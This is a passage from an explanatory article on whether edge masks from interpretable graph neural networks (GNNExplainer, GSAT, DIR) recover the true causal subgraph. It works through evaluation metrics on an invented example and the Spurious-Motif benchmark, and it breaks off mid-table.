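# Do edge masks from interpretable graph neural networks recover the true causal subgraph?

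## Edge masks, causal subgraphs and what it means to recover one

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as input. A graph is a set of nodes, with edges joining some pairs of them. Chemists use these models to predict what a molecule will do, and particle physicists use them to sort collisions by the hits in a detector. Some graph neural networks return both a prediction and a score for every edge, usually between 0 and 1. These scores are called an edge mask, and users read the high-scoring edges as the reason for the prediction. Researchers want to know whether those edges are the ones that determine the right answer. They can check this only where they already know which edges determine it, and even then people mean different things when they call a mask correct.

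### Graphs and message passing

A molecule is naturally represented as a graph, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. Sanchez-Lengeling, Reif and colleagues (2021) draw caffeine this way in *A Gentle Introduction to Graph Neural Networks*. Each node has a list of numbers, called its features, which might record the atom's element and charge. The relevant task here is graph classification, where the model assigns one label to the whole graph, such as "mutagenic" (liable to cause mutations) or "not mutagenic".

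Most graph neural networks work by message passing. Rutgers University's *Chemical Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (2026), a set of lecture notes, splits one round of it into three steps. For each pair of neighbours u and v, a small neural network computes a message m(u→v) from the two nodes' current vectors and the features of the bond. Each node then adds up the messages that reach it. A second small network combines that sum with the node's old vector h(v) to give a new one:

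new h(v) = update( h(v), sum over neighbours u of m(u→v) )

Nitrobenzene, for example, is a ring of six carbon atoms with a nitro group (one nitrogen and two oxygens) on one of the carbons. After one round, that carbon's vector reflects its nitrogen neighbour. After two rounds it also reflects the oxygens, because the nitrogen's vector already reflected them after round one. In general, k rounds let information travel k bonds. At the end, a readout step sums or averages all the node vectors, and a small network turns the result into a prediction.

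Many tests of edge masks use graphs simpler than molecules. A typical test graph consists of a "house" joined by a single edge to a larger graph, such as a tree. The house has five nodes and six edges, which form a square with a triangle for a roof. The house is called the motif and the tree is called the base, and the dataset's designer makes the label depend only on the motif.

### How a mask enters the computation

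An edge mask changes one thing in the formula above. It multiplies each neighbour's message by the score a(u,v) of the edge that carries it:

new h(v) = update( h(v), sum over neighbours u of a(u,v) · m(u→v) )

The corner of the house where the tree joins on has three neighbours, two in the house and one in the tree. If every message equals 1, the plain sum is 3. With scores of 0.9 on the two house edges and 0.1 on the edge to the tree, the weighted sum is 1.9, close to the 2 that the corner would receive if the edge to the tree were removed. Sui, Lin and colleagues (2021) write the same operation with matrices in *Causal Attention for Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Classification*. They multiply the adjacency matrix, a table with a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge, entry by entry with a matrix of scores, and run an ordinary layer on the product.

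A score of zero stops messages from passing along an edge but leaves its end nodes in place. Their features still reach the readout, so a model can use a node even when all its edges look unimportant. Some designs prevent this, such as the DIR model in *Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which keeps only the nodes that its selected edges touch.

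Scores in the middle of the range are harder to interpret. *How Interpretable Are Interpretable Graph Neural Networks?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2024) points out that in a model with more than one layer, giving an edge a weight of 0.5 produces a different result from including it half the time. This matters because a score of 0.5 is naturally read as an even chance that the edge belongs to the explanation. If a signal crosses an edge in one round and comes back over it in the next, it returns at a quarter of its strength when the edge has a weight of 0.5, but at half strength on average when the edge is present half the time. So the prediction from a "soft" masked graph need not equal the average prediction over the subgraphs that the mask is supposed to represent.

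### Masks built into the model and masks fitted afterwards

An interpretable graph neural network produces its own mask and predicts from the masked graph. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, write it as

f(G) = g(e(G))

Here e is the extractor, which takes the whole graph G and returns it with scores attached, and g is the classifier, which predicts the label from what e returns. The extractor is usually a graph neural network itself. *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism* (Miao, Liu and Li, 2022) introduced GSAT, a model whose extractor runs message passing, then feeds the vectors of each edge's two end nodes through a small network that outputs a number between 0 and 1. To show a person a subgraph, one keeps the edges that score above some threshold, or the K highest.

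Training adjusts the extractor and the classifier together, usually with graph labels alone and no labels for which edges are correct. Because the scores multiply the messages, the classifier's error passes back through them, and training raises the score of any edge whose message helps predict the right label. A mask that gave every edge a score of 1 would keep all the information, so designers either penalize how much the mask lets through or fix the share of edges it may keep.

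A post-hoc explainer starts from a trained model. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known example. It freezes the model, takes one prediction, and attaches an adjustable number to each edge of the input. It squashes these numbers into the range from 0 to 1 to form a mask, multiplies the adjacency matrix by the mask, and feeds the result to the frozen model. Gradient descent then adjusts the mask to raise the probability that the model gives to its original prediction. Extra terms in the objective push the mask to be small and its scores to be close to 0 or 1. Finally, the method discards the low-scoring edges.

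The original prediction never depended on a mask of this kind. Miao and colleagues argue that because the frozen model learned from whole graphs, and masked graphs follow a different distribution, its response to masked graphs may be a poor guide to which edges carry the label. They favour training the extractor and classifier jointly, so that the classifier also learns from masked graphs. That argument seems right, but joint training creates another problem. The extractor processes the entire graph before it scores any edges, and the classifier can learn to respond to whatever pattern of scores results. A mask can therefore be essential to the computation and still misrepresent which parts of the graph the computation depends on.

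### What causes the label and what goes along with it

Most of this literature shares a simple causal model of the data. In Wu and colleagues' version, a graph G consists of a causal part C and a non-causal part S, and only C determines the label Y. In the motif example, C is the house and S is the tree. The two parts may be unrelated, C may influence S, or a third factor may influence both. In the last two cases, S can correlate with Y without affecting it, which makes S a spurious subgraph.

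Wu and colleagues illustrate this with houses that sit on a tree 90% of the time, and on a ladder-shaped or wheel-shaped base 5% of the time each. If two other motifs are equally common and each has its own most common base, with the same percentages, a model that ignores the motif and guesses from the base is right 90% of the time. In a chemical example from Sui and colleagues, the nitro group makes a molecule mutagenic, but most of the mutagenic molecules in the training data also contain carbon rings, so a model can learn to rely on the rings instead.

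Formally, the label, Y, is independent of the rest of the graph, S, given the causal part, C. Once you know the causal part, you learn nothing more about the label from the rest. For example, among graphs that contain a house, the share labeled "house" is the same whether the base is a tree or a wheel. The condition "given C" matters because someone who cannot see the motif learns a lot about the label from the base.

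These assumptions about the data fit some tasks better than others. In one of Azzolin and colleagues' datasets, the label is whether a graph has more blue nodes than red ones, so the causal part is nearly the whole graph and there is no small subgraph to find. Miao and colleagues give the hydroxyl group (-OH) as the part of a molecule that indicates solubility in water, but they say that such molecules are often soluble, which is a weaker claim than that C determines Y.

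The same letters can also describe the model instead of the data. In Sui and colleagues' diagram, C and S both feed into the network's internal representation of the graph, and Y is the network's prediction. S influences Y here because an ordinary network uses everything that helps it predict. The true label can be independent of the base given the motif even when the predicted label is not, and much of the confusion about masks comes from treating the two labels as the same.

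### Three things that "correct" can mean

Someone who says that a mask gives the correct explanation may mean that it matches C, the part of the graph that causes the label. This is usually called plausibility, though usage varies. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), a survey, uses the term for an explanation that looks reasonable to a person, while *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions* (2026) uses it for one that recovers a ground-truth pattern. The speaker may instead mean that the mask matches what the model relies on, which is called faithfulness, or that the model relies on C, which is a claim about the model alone.

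*Towards Understanding Sensitive and Decisive Patterns in Explainable AI* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2024) makes nearly the same distinction under different names. "Decisive" patterns determine the label regardless of the model. "Sensitive" patterns are the parts of the input that most affect a given model's prediction, which changes a lot when they are removed and little when only they are kept.

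If every match were exact, any two of the three claims would imply the third. For example, if the mask equals both C and what the model uses, then the model uses exactly C. So if any of the claims is false, at most one is true, and it could be any of the three.

The mask can match C even when the model also relies on features outside it. Azzolin and colleagues converted images of handwritten digits into graphs of small patches and coloured two corner patches according to the digit. They then trained models to classify the images while steering the masks towards the digit. The masks matched the digit almost perfectly. But when they swapped the corner colours for those of other digits, one model's accuracy fell from 100% to 0.1%. Blacking out the digit also reduced its accuracy to about 10%, so the model depended on both the digit and the corner colours, although its mask highlighted only the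 digit.

A mask can match the model while both miss C. In the earlier example of a house attached to a tree, if the network has learned to classify by the base and the mask highlights the base, the mask is faithful. It would be very useful to a developer who wants to know why the network fails on houses with wheel bases, but it would give the wrong answer to a scientist who wants to know what defines a house.

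The remaining case is a model that relies on C behind a mask that hides it. In the red-and-blue dataset, every graph also contains one green and one violet node, which have no bearing on the label. Azzolin and colleagues describe an extractor that compares the numbers of red and blue nodes, then highlights the violet node if blue is ahead and the green one otherwise. The classifier only has to read off the colour. Every prediction is right and rests on the right evidence, and the mask points at a node that is present in every graph of either class. (The scores here sit on nodes, but the analysis carries over to edges.)

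Matches are partial in practice, so a mask can overlap heavily with both the true subgraph and the part the model uses, even if those two overlap less. For example, if all three contain ten edges, the mask can share eight with each of the other two, while those two share only six with each other.

Zhu and colleagues compared thirteen methods, which scored points instead of edges, on four scientific datasets. Post-hoc explanations followed the sensitive patterns fairly well and the decisive ones poorly. They also varied greatly between accurate models that differed only in their random seed. Those models share the same task and the same decisive pattern, so explanations that disagree cannot all match it. However, averaging the explanations of several models brought them closer to the decisive pattern, and the sensitive patterns of more accurate models tended to coincide more with the decisive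 one. High accuracy is therefore some evidence that a model relies on C, though the tree bases show how a biased dataset can weaken that evidence.

### Where a known answer comes from

Scoring a mask against C requires knowing C, which ordinary data do not contain. As Wu and colleagues note, training supplies only graphs and their labels. More data of the same kind may not help. If every house sat on a tree and every tree carried a house, no number of examples would show which of the two set the label. Finding out takes an intervention, such as putting a house on a wheel and observing the label. For a molecule, that means making a new compound and testing it, and removing a group rarely leaves everything else unchanged.

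Researchers get round this by planting the answer or by assuming it. With a planted motif, they know C because they wrote the rule that assigns the label, but that rule is usually much simpler than anything in nature. Zhu and colleagues wanted more realistic data and took their answers from scientific principles. In one of their datasets, the task is to predict whether a rare particle decay into three muons occurred in a collision. The decisive points are the detector hits that the muons left, which is about as firm as such an annotation gets. In another, the task is to predict how strongly a small molecule binds to a protein, and the amino acids at the binding site count as the answer. This is reasonable, but binding could also depend on amino acids elsewhere, or on only a few of those at the site.

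Few datasets have annotated explanations, which limits even recent work. *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions* tests plausibility on only two datasets because no others in its collection have these annotations. The shortage also affects people who use the methods. Miao and colleagues tracked several post-hoc explainers during training on Mutag, a set of molecules for which the correct explanation is assumed. PGExplainer and GraphMask found good masks within the first five to ten passes through the data. After that, their masks got much worse while their training loss kept falling, so a user with no annotated edges would have seen only the falling loss.

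## One small graph checked by eye and by number

Even with a planted motif, people have to judge how closely a mask matches it, either by drawing the mask on the graph or by computing a score. Both methods can mislead, which is easiest to see on a small graph whose edges can be counted by hand.

The example in this section is invented. The graph has 20 edges: 6 in a house, 13 in a tree, and 1 that joins the two. The house determines the label. A mask gives each edge a score. By score, the house edges rank 1st, 2nd, 4th, 7th, 9th and 12th, and the joining edge ranks 3rd.

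### Counting the hits

Precision at K is the share of the K highest-scored edges that belong to the true subgraph. The top five contain three house edges, so precision at 5 is 3/5 = 0.60. Random scores would give 6/20 = 0.30 on average. Recall at K is the share of the true edges that appear in the top K, here 3/6 = 0.50. Recall at 5 can be at most 5/6 because there are six true edges. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), which comes to 0.55.

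All of these measures depend on a cut-off, and the order of the edges on either side of it doesn't affect them. If the house edges in places 7, 9 and 12 fell to 18, 19 and 20, precision at 5 would still be 0.60, even though half of the house edges would rank below every tree edge.

Average precision uses the whole ranking. Go down the list, note the precision so far at each true edge, and take the mean:

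(1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4 + 4/7 + 5/9 + 6/12) / 6 ≈ 0.73

Average precision is one way to compute the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC or PR-AUC). Its usual random baseline, the share of true items (here 0.30), is too low for short lists, as Bestgen (2015) shows in *Exact Expected Average Precision of the Random Baseline for System Evaluation*. With two true items among five, average precision has a mean of 0.593 over the ten possible orderings, well above the 0.40 share. For 6 true edges among 20, Bestgen's procedure gives a baseline of about 0.40, so the score of 0.73 is about 0.33 above chance rather than 0.43.

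ROC-AUC is the fraction of pairs of one house edge and one non-house edge in which the house edge scores higher. There are 6 × 14 = 84 such pairs. The house edge in place 4 has one non-house edge above it, and those in places 7, 9 and 12 have three, four and six. That makes 14 pairs in the wrong order, so ROC-AUC is 70/84, or about 0.83, where chance is 0.5. ROC-AUC remains the main measure of mask quality in recent work such as *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026).

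### The same mask on a larger tree

Now add 80 tree edges, all scored below the original 20.

| | 20 edges | Random, 20 edges | 100 edges | Random, 100 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision at 5 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| Recall at 5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| F1 at 5 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Average precision | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| ROC-AUC | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.975 | 0.50 |

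Someone who looks at the five top-ranked edges sees the same mix of right and wrong as before. ROC-AUC rises because the new edges add 480 pairs, all in the right order. On a large graph, ROC-AUC can therefore be high even when the shortlist is useless. For example, if the house edges ranked 6th to 11th out of 100, ROC-AUC would be about 0.95 with no house edge in the top five.

Precision at 5 has the opposite weakness. It stays at 0.60 although the task has become much harder. That score is twice the chance level in the small graph and ten times chance in the large one. Plain accuracy, the share of edges that the mask classifies correctly, is worse than either metric, because a mask that selects nothing still classifies 94 of the 100 edges correctly. Rathee, Anand and colleagues (2022) report in *BAGEL*, a benchmark for explainers, that earlier work switched from accuracy to precision because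 accuracy is misleadingly high when explanations are small.

The gap between ROC-AUC and PR-AUC also appears in real results. Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues (2021), in *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, tested GNNExplainer on a graph with 80 planted houses, where the model had to label each node by its position in a house. ROC-AUC was 0.98 both for nodes at the top of a house and for the "shoulder" nodes below the roof, but PR-AUC was 0.69 for the top nodes and 0.51 for the shoulder nodes.

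*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) studies the related problem of finding which connections inside a transformer, the type of network behind language models, carry out a known computation. In the median case, 5.7% of the edges belonged to the true answer, close to the house's share of the 100-edge graph. The paper's selected model had a median ROC-AUC of 0.946. When it could keep no more edges than the true answer contained, its median precision was 0.534 and its median recall was 0.462. Removing message passing lowered ROC-AUC by only 0.02, but precision fell to 0.381 and recall to 0.300.

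*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) gives some support for replacing ROC-AUC with average precision. In its sanity checks on explanations of individual neurons, accuracy and AUC failed when the relevant concept was rare, while F1 and AUPRC passed. But McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that AUPRC is not generally the better measure for rare classes and can unduly favour improvements in subgroups where true cases are more common.

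ROC-AUC also has an advantage on small graphs, because it uses every edge and random scores are therefore less likely to do well on it. In the 20-edge example, random scores reach a precision at 5 of 0.60 about 13% of the time, but a ROC-AUC of 0.83 only about 1% of the time. It makes sense to report both metrics, along with the share of true edges so that readers can work out the baseline.

### Looking at the picture

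Researchers usually draw an edge mask with darker lines for higher-scoring edges and colour the nodes of the true motif. Miao and colleagues draw GSAT's masks this way, with the motif's nodes in pink. A good mask has dark lines between pink nodes and faint lines elsewhere. Their datasets of sentences and of molecules that may inhibit HIV have no annotated motifs, so such drawings are the only check on those masks.

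A drawing shows where a mask's errors are, which a single number cannot. In the example, a viewer would notice that the stray edge in third place touches the house, a milder mistake than a dark edge at the far end of the tree. A viewer would also see whether the low-scoring house edges all belong to the roof.

The trouble starts with how authors turn scores into darkness. Before drawing, Miao and colleagues rescale the scores within each graph:

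rescaled p = (p − min) / (max − min)

Suppose the 20 scores run in equal steps from 0.82 for the top edge to 0.80 for the bottom one. Rescaling turns 0.82 into 1, 0.81 into 0.5 and 0.80 into 0. The house edges then have an average darkness of 0.75 and the other edges 0.39, so the house stands out. But the classifier multiplies messages by the raw scores, which average 0.815 on the house and 0.808 elsewhere. Even the top edge's score is only 2.5% larger than the bottom edge's, so messages on every edge keep about 80% of their original strength. The mask therefore does very little to stop the classifier from using the tree, though finding out whether it does use the tree takes a test that changes the graph.

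The numbers are invented, but the worry is realistic. As *i-WiViG* (2025) notes, one term in GSAT's training objective is smallest when all the scores equal a single preset value, which Miao and colleagues usually set to 0.7. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2024) plotted GSAT's raw scores for a batch of graphs with planted motifs in *Improving Subgraph Extraction for Graph Invariant Learning via Graph Sinkhorn Attention*. The scores of motif and background edges overlapped substantially. They were introducing a rival method, so they had a reason to choose a batch that made GSAT look bad. Their plot format is still a good one. Each row is a graph, with its edges ordered from highest to lowest score and coloured by raw value.

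Rescaling also gives every graph a fully dark edge and an invisible one, so random scores produce as much contrast as informative ones. Drawing the unscaled scores for all graphs on one colour scale from 0 to 1, printed beside the drawings, fixes this. Ranking metrics don't reveal the problem because rescaling preserves the order of edges within a graph, and ROC-AUC is 0.83 with or without it.

The share of the mask's total weight that falls on the true edges gives a better warning. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) uses a similar measure for nodes. In the example, the house has 30% of the raw weight, the same share it would have if every edge scored equally. Rescaling the scores would raise its share to 45%, so this measure also needs raw scores.

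Drawings can also mislead because authors choose which ones to show. Random scores put at least four house edges in the top five in about 1.4% of 20-edge graphs. In a test set of 1,000 such graphs, an author could find around 14 that look convincing, enough to fill a figure, even though the mask contains no information. Choosing the graphs at random, and saying so, prevents this. Including the lowest-scoring graphs as well shows readers how the method fails, which is often more useful than another success.

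For the numerical check, *Measuring What Matters* (2026) recommends 50 to 100 instances for a first assessment and 200 to 500 for a robust one, spread across classes or levels of model confidence. This advice is for explanations for single nodes and edges, but it seems sensible for whole graphs too.

### Where to cut the ranking

In the example, F1 is 0.50 if you keep the top six edges and 0.67 if you keep the top nine. Trying every cut-off and reporting the best F1 means using the known house to choose which edges go into the explanation.

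Keeping six edges because the house has six is a subtler form of the same leak. Himmelhuber and colleagues object that someone with real data doesn't know how many edges the right answer has. The number kept also affects recall a lot. For nodes at the top of a house, GNNExplainer's recall was 0.65 with 6 edges and 0.98 with 20. They suggest searching for the best number on a test set, but this removes the leak only if the reported score comes from different graphs.

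On synthetic graphs, Lin, Sun and colleagues (2020, *Graph Neural Networks Including Sparse Interpretability*) used the highest threshold that left at least as many nodes as the motif has. On real datasets they didn't know the motif's size, so they set the minimum to 15 nodes and judged the results by eye.

*B-cos GNNs* (2026) deliberately keeps as many nodes as the true set contains and computes the Jaccard index, the number of items two sets share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. In the example, the top six edges and the house share three edges and together cover nine, so the Jaccard index is 0.33, while precision and recall at 6 are both 0.50. Using the true size seems fair for comparing methods, because all of them get the same help, but it gives an optimistic estimate of what a user would see.

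A fixed threshold can be set without knowing the true edges. *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.metric.basic*, from the graph neural network library PyTorch Geometric, cuts the mask at 0.5 by default to compute precision, recall and F1. With scores between 0.80 and 0.82, all 20 edges pass. Recall is then 1, precision 0.30 and F1 0.46, which reveals the flatness that rescaling hid. However, a mask that ranked every edge correctly would get a recall of zero if its scores were all between 0.1 and 0.3.

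### What goes into the count

Several decisions that papers often leave to a footnote can move these figures as much as a change of method.

The ROC-AUC for several graphs depends on how you combine them. Suppose you have two 20-edge graphs. In the first, the house edges all score 0.6 and the others 0.5, while in the second the scores are 0.4 and 0.3. Each mask ranks its own graph perfectly, so the average ROC-AUC is 1. If you pool the 40 edges first, it drops to 0.75, because the first graph's tree edges outrank the second graph's house edges. Rescaling each graph's scores before pooling would bring it back to 1. Pooling suits users who will apply one threshold to every graph, while averaging suits those who examine graphs one at a time. PyTorch Geometric's function flattens the masks it receives, so passing in a whole batch gives the pooled figure. Pooling also creates a problem like the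 one McDermott and colleagues describe, since average precision may favor improvements on small graphs, where the motif is a larger share of the edges.

Software often stores an undirected edge as two directed ones. If both copies have the same score, the top five entries in the example are two copies of the first edge, two of the second and one of the third. Four of the five belong to the house, so precision at 5 rises from 0.60 to 0.80 with no change in the mask. ROC-AUC stays the same. The two copies can also have different scores, as in GSAT, which computes each score from an ordered pair of nodes. An evaluator then has to average them, take the larger one or treat them separately.

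The joining edge could be counted as right or wrong. Counting it as an error gives the ROC-AUC of 0.83. Excluding it from the scoring gives 0.87, and counting it as correct gives 0.89 and raises precision at 5 to 0.80. Node annotations don't resolve the ambiguity, because only one end of the edge is in the house.

When a graph contains several motifs, the edges a correct mask must cover depend on how the label is defined. Miao and colleagues built graphs with two or three houses and used the number of houses as the class, so a correct mask has to cover all of them. If the label were instead "contains a house", one complete house would be enough, and a mask that highlighted only one of two houses would be a good explanation with a recall of just 0.5. Precision at 5 can be perfect whether the mask covers one house or all of them, since a single house has enough edges to fill the top five.

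When Tan and colleagues drew the ROC curve using every available threshold instead of ten preset subgraph sizes, a different method had the highest median ROC-AUC.

### Random and inverted masks

Scoring a random mask with exactly the same code is the easiest way to guard against most of these problems. It is especially useful for lenient measures, such as the top-5 hit rate also reported in the work on disease-associated hubs, which counts a graph as a success if at least one true node is among the five highest-scoring. If this measure were applied to edges in the 20-edge example, random scores would succeed 87% of the time. The spread of the random results matters as well as their mean, and *Average Precision at Cutoff k under Random Rankings* (2025) derives formulas for both for average precision.

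Inverting a mask, by reversing the order of its edges, catches a different failure. Reversal turns a ROC-AUC of 0.83 into 0.17, so any mask that scores below 0.5 would score higher if inverted. *DAG Matters! GFlowNets Enhanced Explainer For Graph Neural Networks* (2023) reports an AUC of 0.133 for the post-hoc method PGExplainer on BA-2Motifs, a dataset whose graphs contain either a house or a five-node ring. Inverting those masks would give 0.867. Miao and colleagues got 0.846 for the same method on the same dataset, averaged over ten separately trained models. They also quote 0.926 from the paper that introduced PGExplainer, where the result came from one selected model.

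A score far below chance means that the masks distinguish motif edges from other edges but tend to score them lower. The cause could be the trained model, the explainer's settings or a bug. Smaller differences also appear between papers that test the same explainer. *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models* (2022) reports a ROC-AUC of 99% for GNNExplainer after retraining the underlying model, compared with 92.5% in the original paper. A gap of a few points between methods in different papers is therefore weak evidence that one of them is better.

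### Errors that are not equally bad

The metrics so far treat every edge outside the house alike. Most benchmarks label only the motif, so a mask that spreads its errors evenly over a graph can get the same score as one that concentrates them on a spurious subgraph. Concentrated errors are much more worrying because they suggest the model may have learned a shortcut.

Telling them apart requires labels for the spurious part. If the designer planted that part, the labels are already available, and one can report the share of the mask's weight that falls on it. In the example with scores from 0.80 to 0.82, the 13 tree edges have 65% of the weight, the same as their share of the edges. A much higher share of the weight would suggest that the mask favours the tree.

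To test whether explanations are faithful to the model, Rathee and colleagues planted spurious edges in tasks where the model labels individual nodes. They took nodes that the model had mislabeled, connected each one to training nodes with its correct label, and retrained the model. For the nodes that the retrained model labeled correctly, they computed the precision and recall of these "decoy" edges in the explanation. High scores suggest that the explanation is faithful, because the change in the prediction is evidence that the model uses the decoys.

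Even without such labels, separate scores for each class and each type of base can reveal a shortcut. Suppose that 90% of the test graphs have tree bases and the other 10% have wheel bases. If the mask's average ROC-AUC is 0.95 on the first group and 0.55 on the second, the overall average is 0.91, even though the mask barely beats chance on graphs with wheel bases.

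## Spurious-Motif and DIR: a planted cause beside a planted shortcut

Comparing a mask's scores across different bases is most informative when the designer has made the base a shortcut. In Spurious-Motif, a synthetic dataset, the motif sets the label, and the base correlates with the label in the training data but not in the test data. Wu and colleagues introduced the dataset in 2022 together with DIR ("discovering invariant rationale"), an interpretable graph neural network meant to highlight the motif and ignore the base. In *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection*, Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026) call Spurious-Motif one of the most challenging benchmarks for interpretable graph learning.

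### How the graphs are made

Each version of the dataset has 18,000 graphs: 9,000 for training, 3,000 for validation and 6,000 for testing. Every graph consists of one motif and one base. The motif is a cycle, a house or a crane, with equal probability, and it alone determines the label. The base is a tree, a ladder or a wheel. Each motif has one matching base, and in the training data a graph with motif C gets base S with probability

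P(S) = b if S matches C, and (1 − b)/2 for each of the other two bases

The paper's numbering pairs cycles with trees, houses with ladders and cranes with wheels. Its opening example puts houses on trees instead, but the pairing doesn't affect the argument. The dataset has versions with b = 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and a balanced version in which the base is independent of the motif.

With b = 0.9, the training set has about 3,000 houses, of which 2,700 are attached to ladders, 150 to trees and 150 to wheels. The other two motifs follow the same pattern. A model that ignores the motif and predicts the one usually paired with the base is right on about 8,100 of the 9,000 training graphs. In the test set, motifs and bases are paired at random, so each of the nine combinations has about 667 graphs and the same model's accuracy falls to the chance rate of one third.

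A model that uses the motif classifies every graph correctly, in training and in testing. The training data therefore favour the motif over the base, because the base is misleading in 900 graphs. But the base is large and the motifs are hard to tell apart. GOOD, a software library for testing graph models on data unlike their training data, includes code for these shapes. The cycle is a ring of five nodes and five edges. The house and the crane are each a square plus a fifth node, which joins two neighbouring corners in the house and two opposite corners in the crane. The house and crane both have six edges, two nodes with three neighbours and three nodes with two, so counting neighbours can't separate them. The node features are random numbers and don't help either.

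### The test graphs are also larger

Graphs average 25.4 nodes and 35.4 edges in the training set, and 88.7 nodes and 131.1 edges in the test set. Wu and colleagues put large bases in the test set to make it differ even more from the training set. The motifs stay the same size, so their share of the edges falls from about 16% to about 4%.

This makes the task harder even for a model that has learned no shortcut. The networks that Wu and colleagues used on this dataset average the node vectors at readout. An ordinary network averages over the whole graph, so the five motif nodes contribute about 20% of the average in a typical training graph and 6% in a typical test graph.

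The balanced version's training data contain no shortcut, yet an ordinary network reaches only 43.0% accuracy on the test graphs. With b = 0.9, it reaches 33.6%. The strongest bias therefore lowers accuracy by about 9 percentage points, but accuracy is already 57 points below perfect without any bias. The change in graph size is the most likely reason for that shortfall, although the similarity of the motifs could also contribute. Measuring accuracy on unbiased test graphs of the original size would show how much the size change matters. Without that measurement, a low score on Spurious-Motif is not by itself evidence that a model follows the base.

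### How DIR chooses its edges

DIR first runs a message-passing network over the whole graph to get a vector z for each node. The score of the edge between nodes i and j is

M(i,j) = σ( z(i) · z(j) )

The dot product z(i) · z(j) is large when the two vectors point the same way, and the sigmoid function σ maps it to a score between 0 and 1. Dot products of 2, 0 and −2 give scores of 0.88, 0.50 and 0.12.

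DIR ranks the edges by score and keeps the top fraction r (0.25 on Spurious-Motif), along with the nodes they touch. The kept edges are the model's estimate of the causal part, and the leftover edges are its estimate of the spurious part. Another network encodes each part separately. One classifier predicts the label from the kept part, and a second predicts it from the leftover part. At test time DIR uses only the prediction from the kept part.

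During training it combines the two predictions, class by class:

joint score = (score from kept part) × σ(score from leftover part)

The leftover part in this formula comes from a different graph than the kept part. DIR stores the leftover parts of the training graphs and pairs each kept part with many of them, and each pair takes the kept part's label. DIR does not join the two parts into a new graph. In GOOD's version of the code, the swap is only the multiplication in this formula.

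For each leftover part s, DIR averages the loss over a batch of kept parts to get a risk R(s). It then minimizes

mean of R(s) + λ × variance of R(s)

If the risks for three leftover parts were 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, the mean would be 0.6 and the variance about 0.05. A model with a risk of 0.6 for all three would have the same mean and no variance, so its DIR loss would be lower, but only by about 0.0005, because λ is 0.01 on this dataset. Removing the variance term still lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 2.8 points, depending on b, though only the drop at b = 0.9 clearly exceeds the reported errors.

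The multiplication makes the model learn more from graphs on which the shortcut fails. Suppose the kept part gives scores of 2 for house, 1 for cycle and 1 for crane, which corresponds to a 58% probability of house, the correct label. If the leftover part is a base that usually comes with houses, it might multiply these by 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3. The probability of house rises to 69%, the loss is small, and the model changes little. If the base usually comes with cycles, the multipliers might be 0.3, 0.9 and 0.3. The probability of house falls to 32% and the loss is three times as large. (This only works for positive scores. A small multiplier moves a negative score up towards zero, which makes its class more likely.)

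DIR can fail because it swaps the parts it has identified itself. Suppose that early in training it selects the bases as causal and treats the motifs as the remainder. The swaps then exchange one motif for another, while each base keeps its label. A classifier that predicts the motif usually paired with the base is right 90% of the time whichever motif is swapped in, so the risk hardly varies and the variance term has almost nothing to penalize. Only the mean-risk term favors the motifs, because a model that selected them could be right 100% of the time, but ordinary training provides that same incentive. Swapping the true bases, which a tester can do on synthetic data, would reveal the model's reliance on them.

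DIR may still help in practice, since it changes which graphs the model learns from. Wu and colleagues found that precision rose steeply early in training and then slowly, while the selected subgraphs changed little after the midpoint. Later training mostly fitted the classifier to edges DIR had already chosen, so a poor early choice may be hard to undo.

The stored leftover parts also come only from training graphs. Wu and colleagues point out that DIR could fail on a kind of base absent from training, such as a star. The large test bases are a milder case of the same problem.

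### What the guarantee assumes

Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a model that minimizes the objective recovers the causal part. The objective in the proof uses real interventions, which set the true spurious part to a chosen value, whereas DIR approximates them by swapping the parts it did not select as causal.

The proof also requires that the graph can be separated into a causal part C and a remainder S, that S does not cause C, and that the label is independent of S given C in every distribution the model might face.

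C must also be unique, meaning that no other subgraph, including any part of S, can play this role. If several subgraphs could, the objective would not favour the right one. In that case Wu and colleagues prefer the smallest, but finding it is computationally intractable on large graphs, so they fix the size of the kept part instead.

The DIR paper's own counterexample shows how separability can fail. Each graph contains several motifs of one type, and the label is that type. The motifs are joined in a line or a ring, and in the training data the arrangement correlates with the label. For example, houses might usually form a ring. The ring is then the spurious feature, but it passes through the houses, so cutting it into two lines breaks the spurious pattern and also loses part of the causal one. A mask could keep every house and drop only the joining edges, but those edges alone don't form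 a ring or a line, so DIR would have no spurious pattern to swap into other graphs.

Uniqueness is doubtful even in Spurious-Motif. A wheel base has a hub joined by spokes to every node on a rim. For any four consecutive rim nodes, the three rim edges between them and the spokes to the first, second and fourth form a house: the hub and the first two nodes make the triangular roof, and the hub and the last three make the square. DIR selects individual edges, so it could keep these six and give the classifier a house taken from the base. Uniqueness would hold if DIR instead selected nodes and kept every edge among them, because the spoke to the third rim node would then be included and the subgraph would no longer be a house.

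### The results in 2022

The main baseline for the masks is graph attention, which learns a weight for each edge without protection against shortcuts. "Standard training" means training an ordinary network to minimize its average error on whole graphs.

| Training data | Accuracy, standard training | Accuracy, DIR | Precision at 5, attention | Precision at 5, DIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 43.0% | 47.0% | 0.183 | 0.257 |
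| b = 0.5 | 39.7% | 45.5% | 0.183 | 0.255 |
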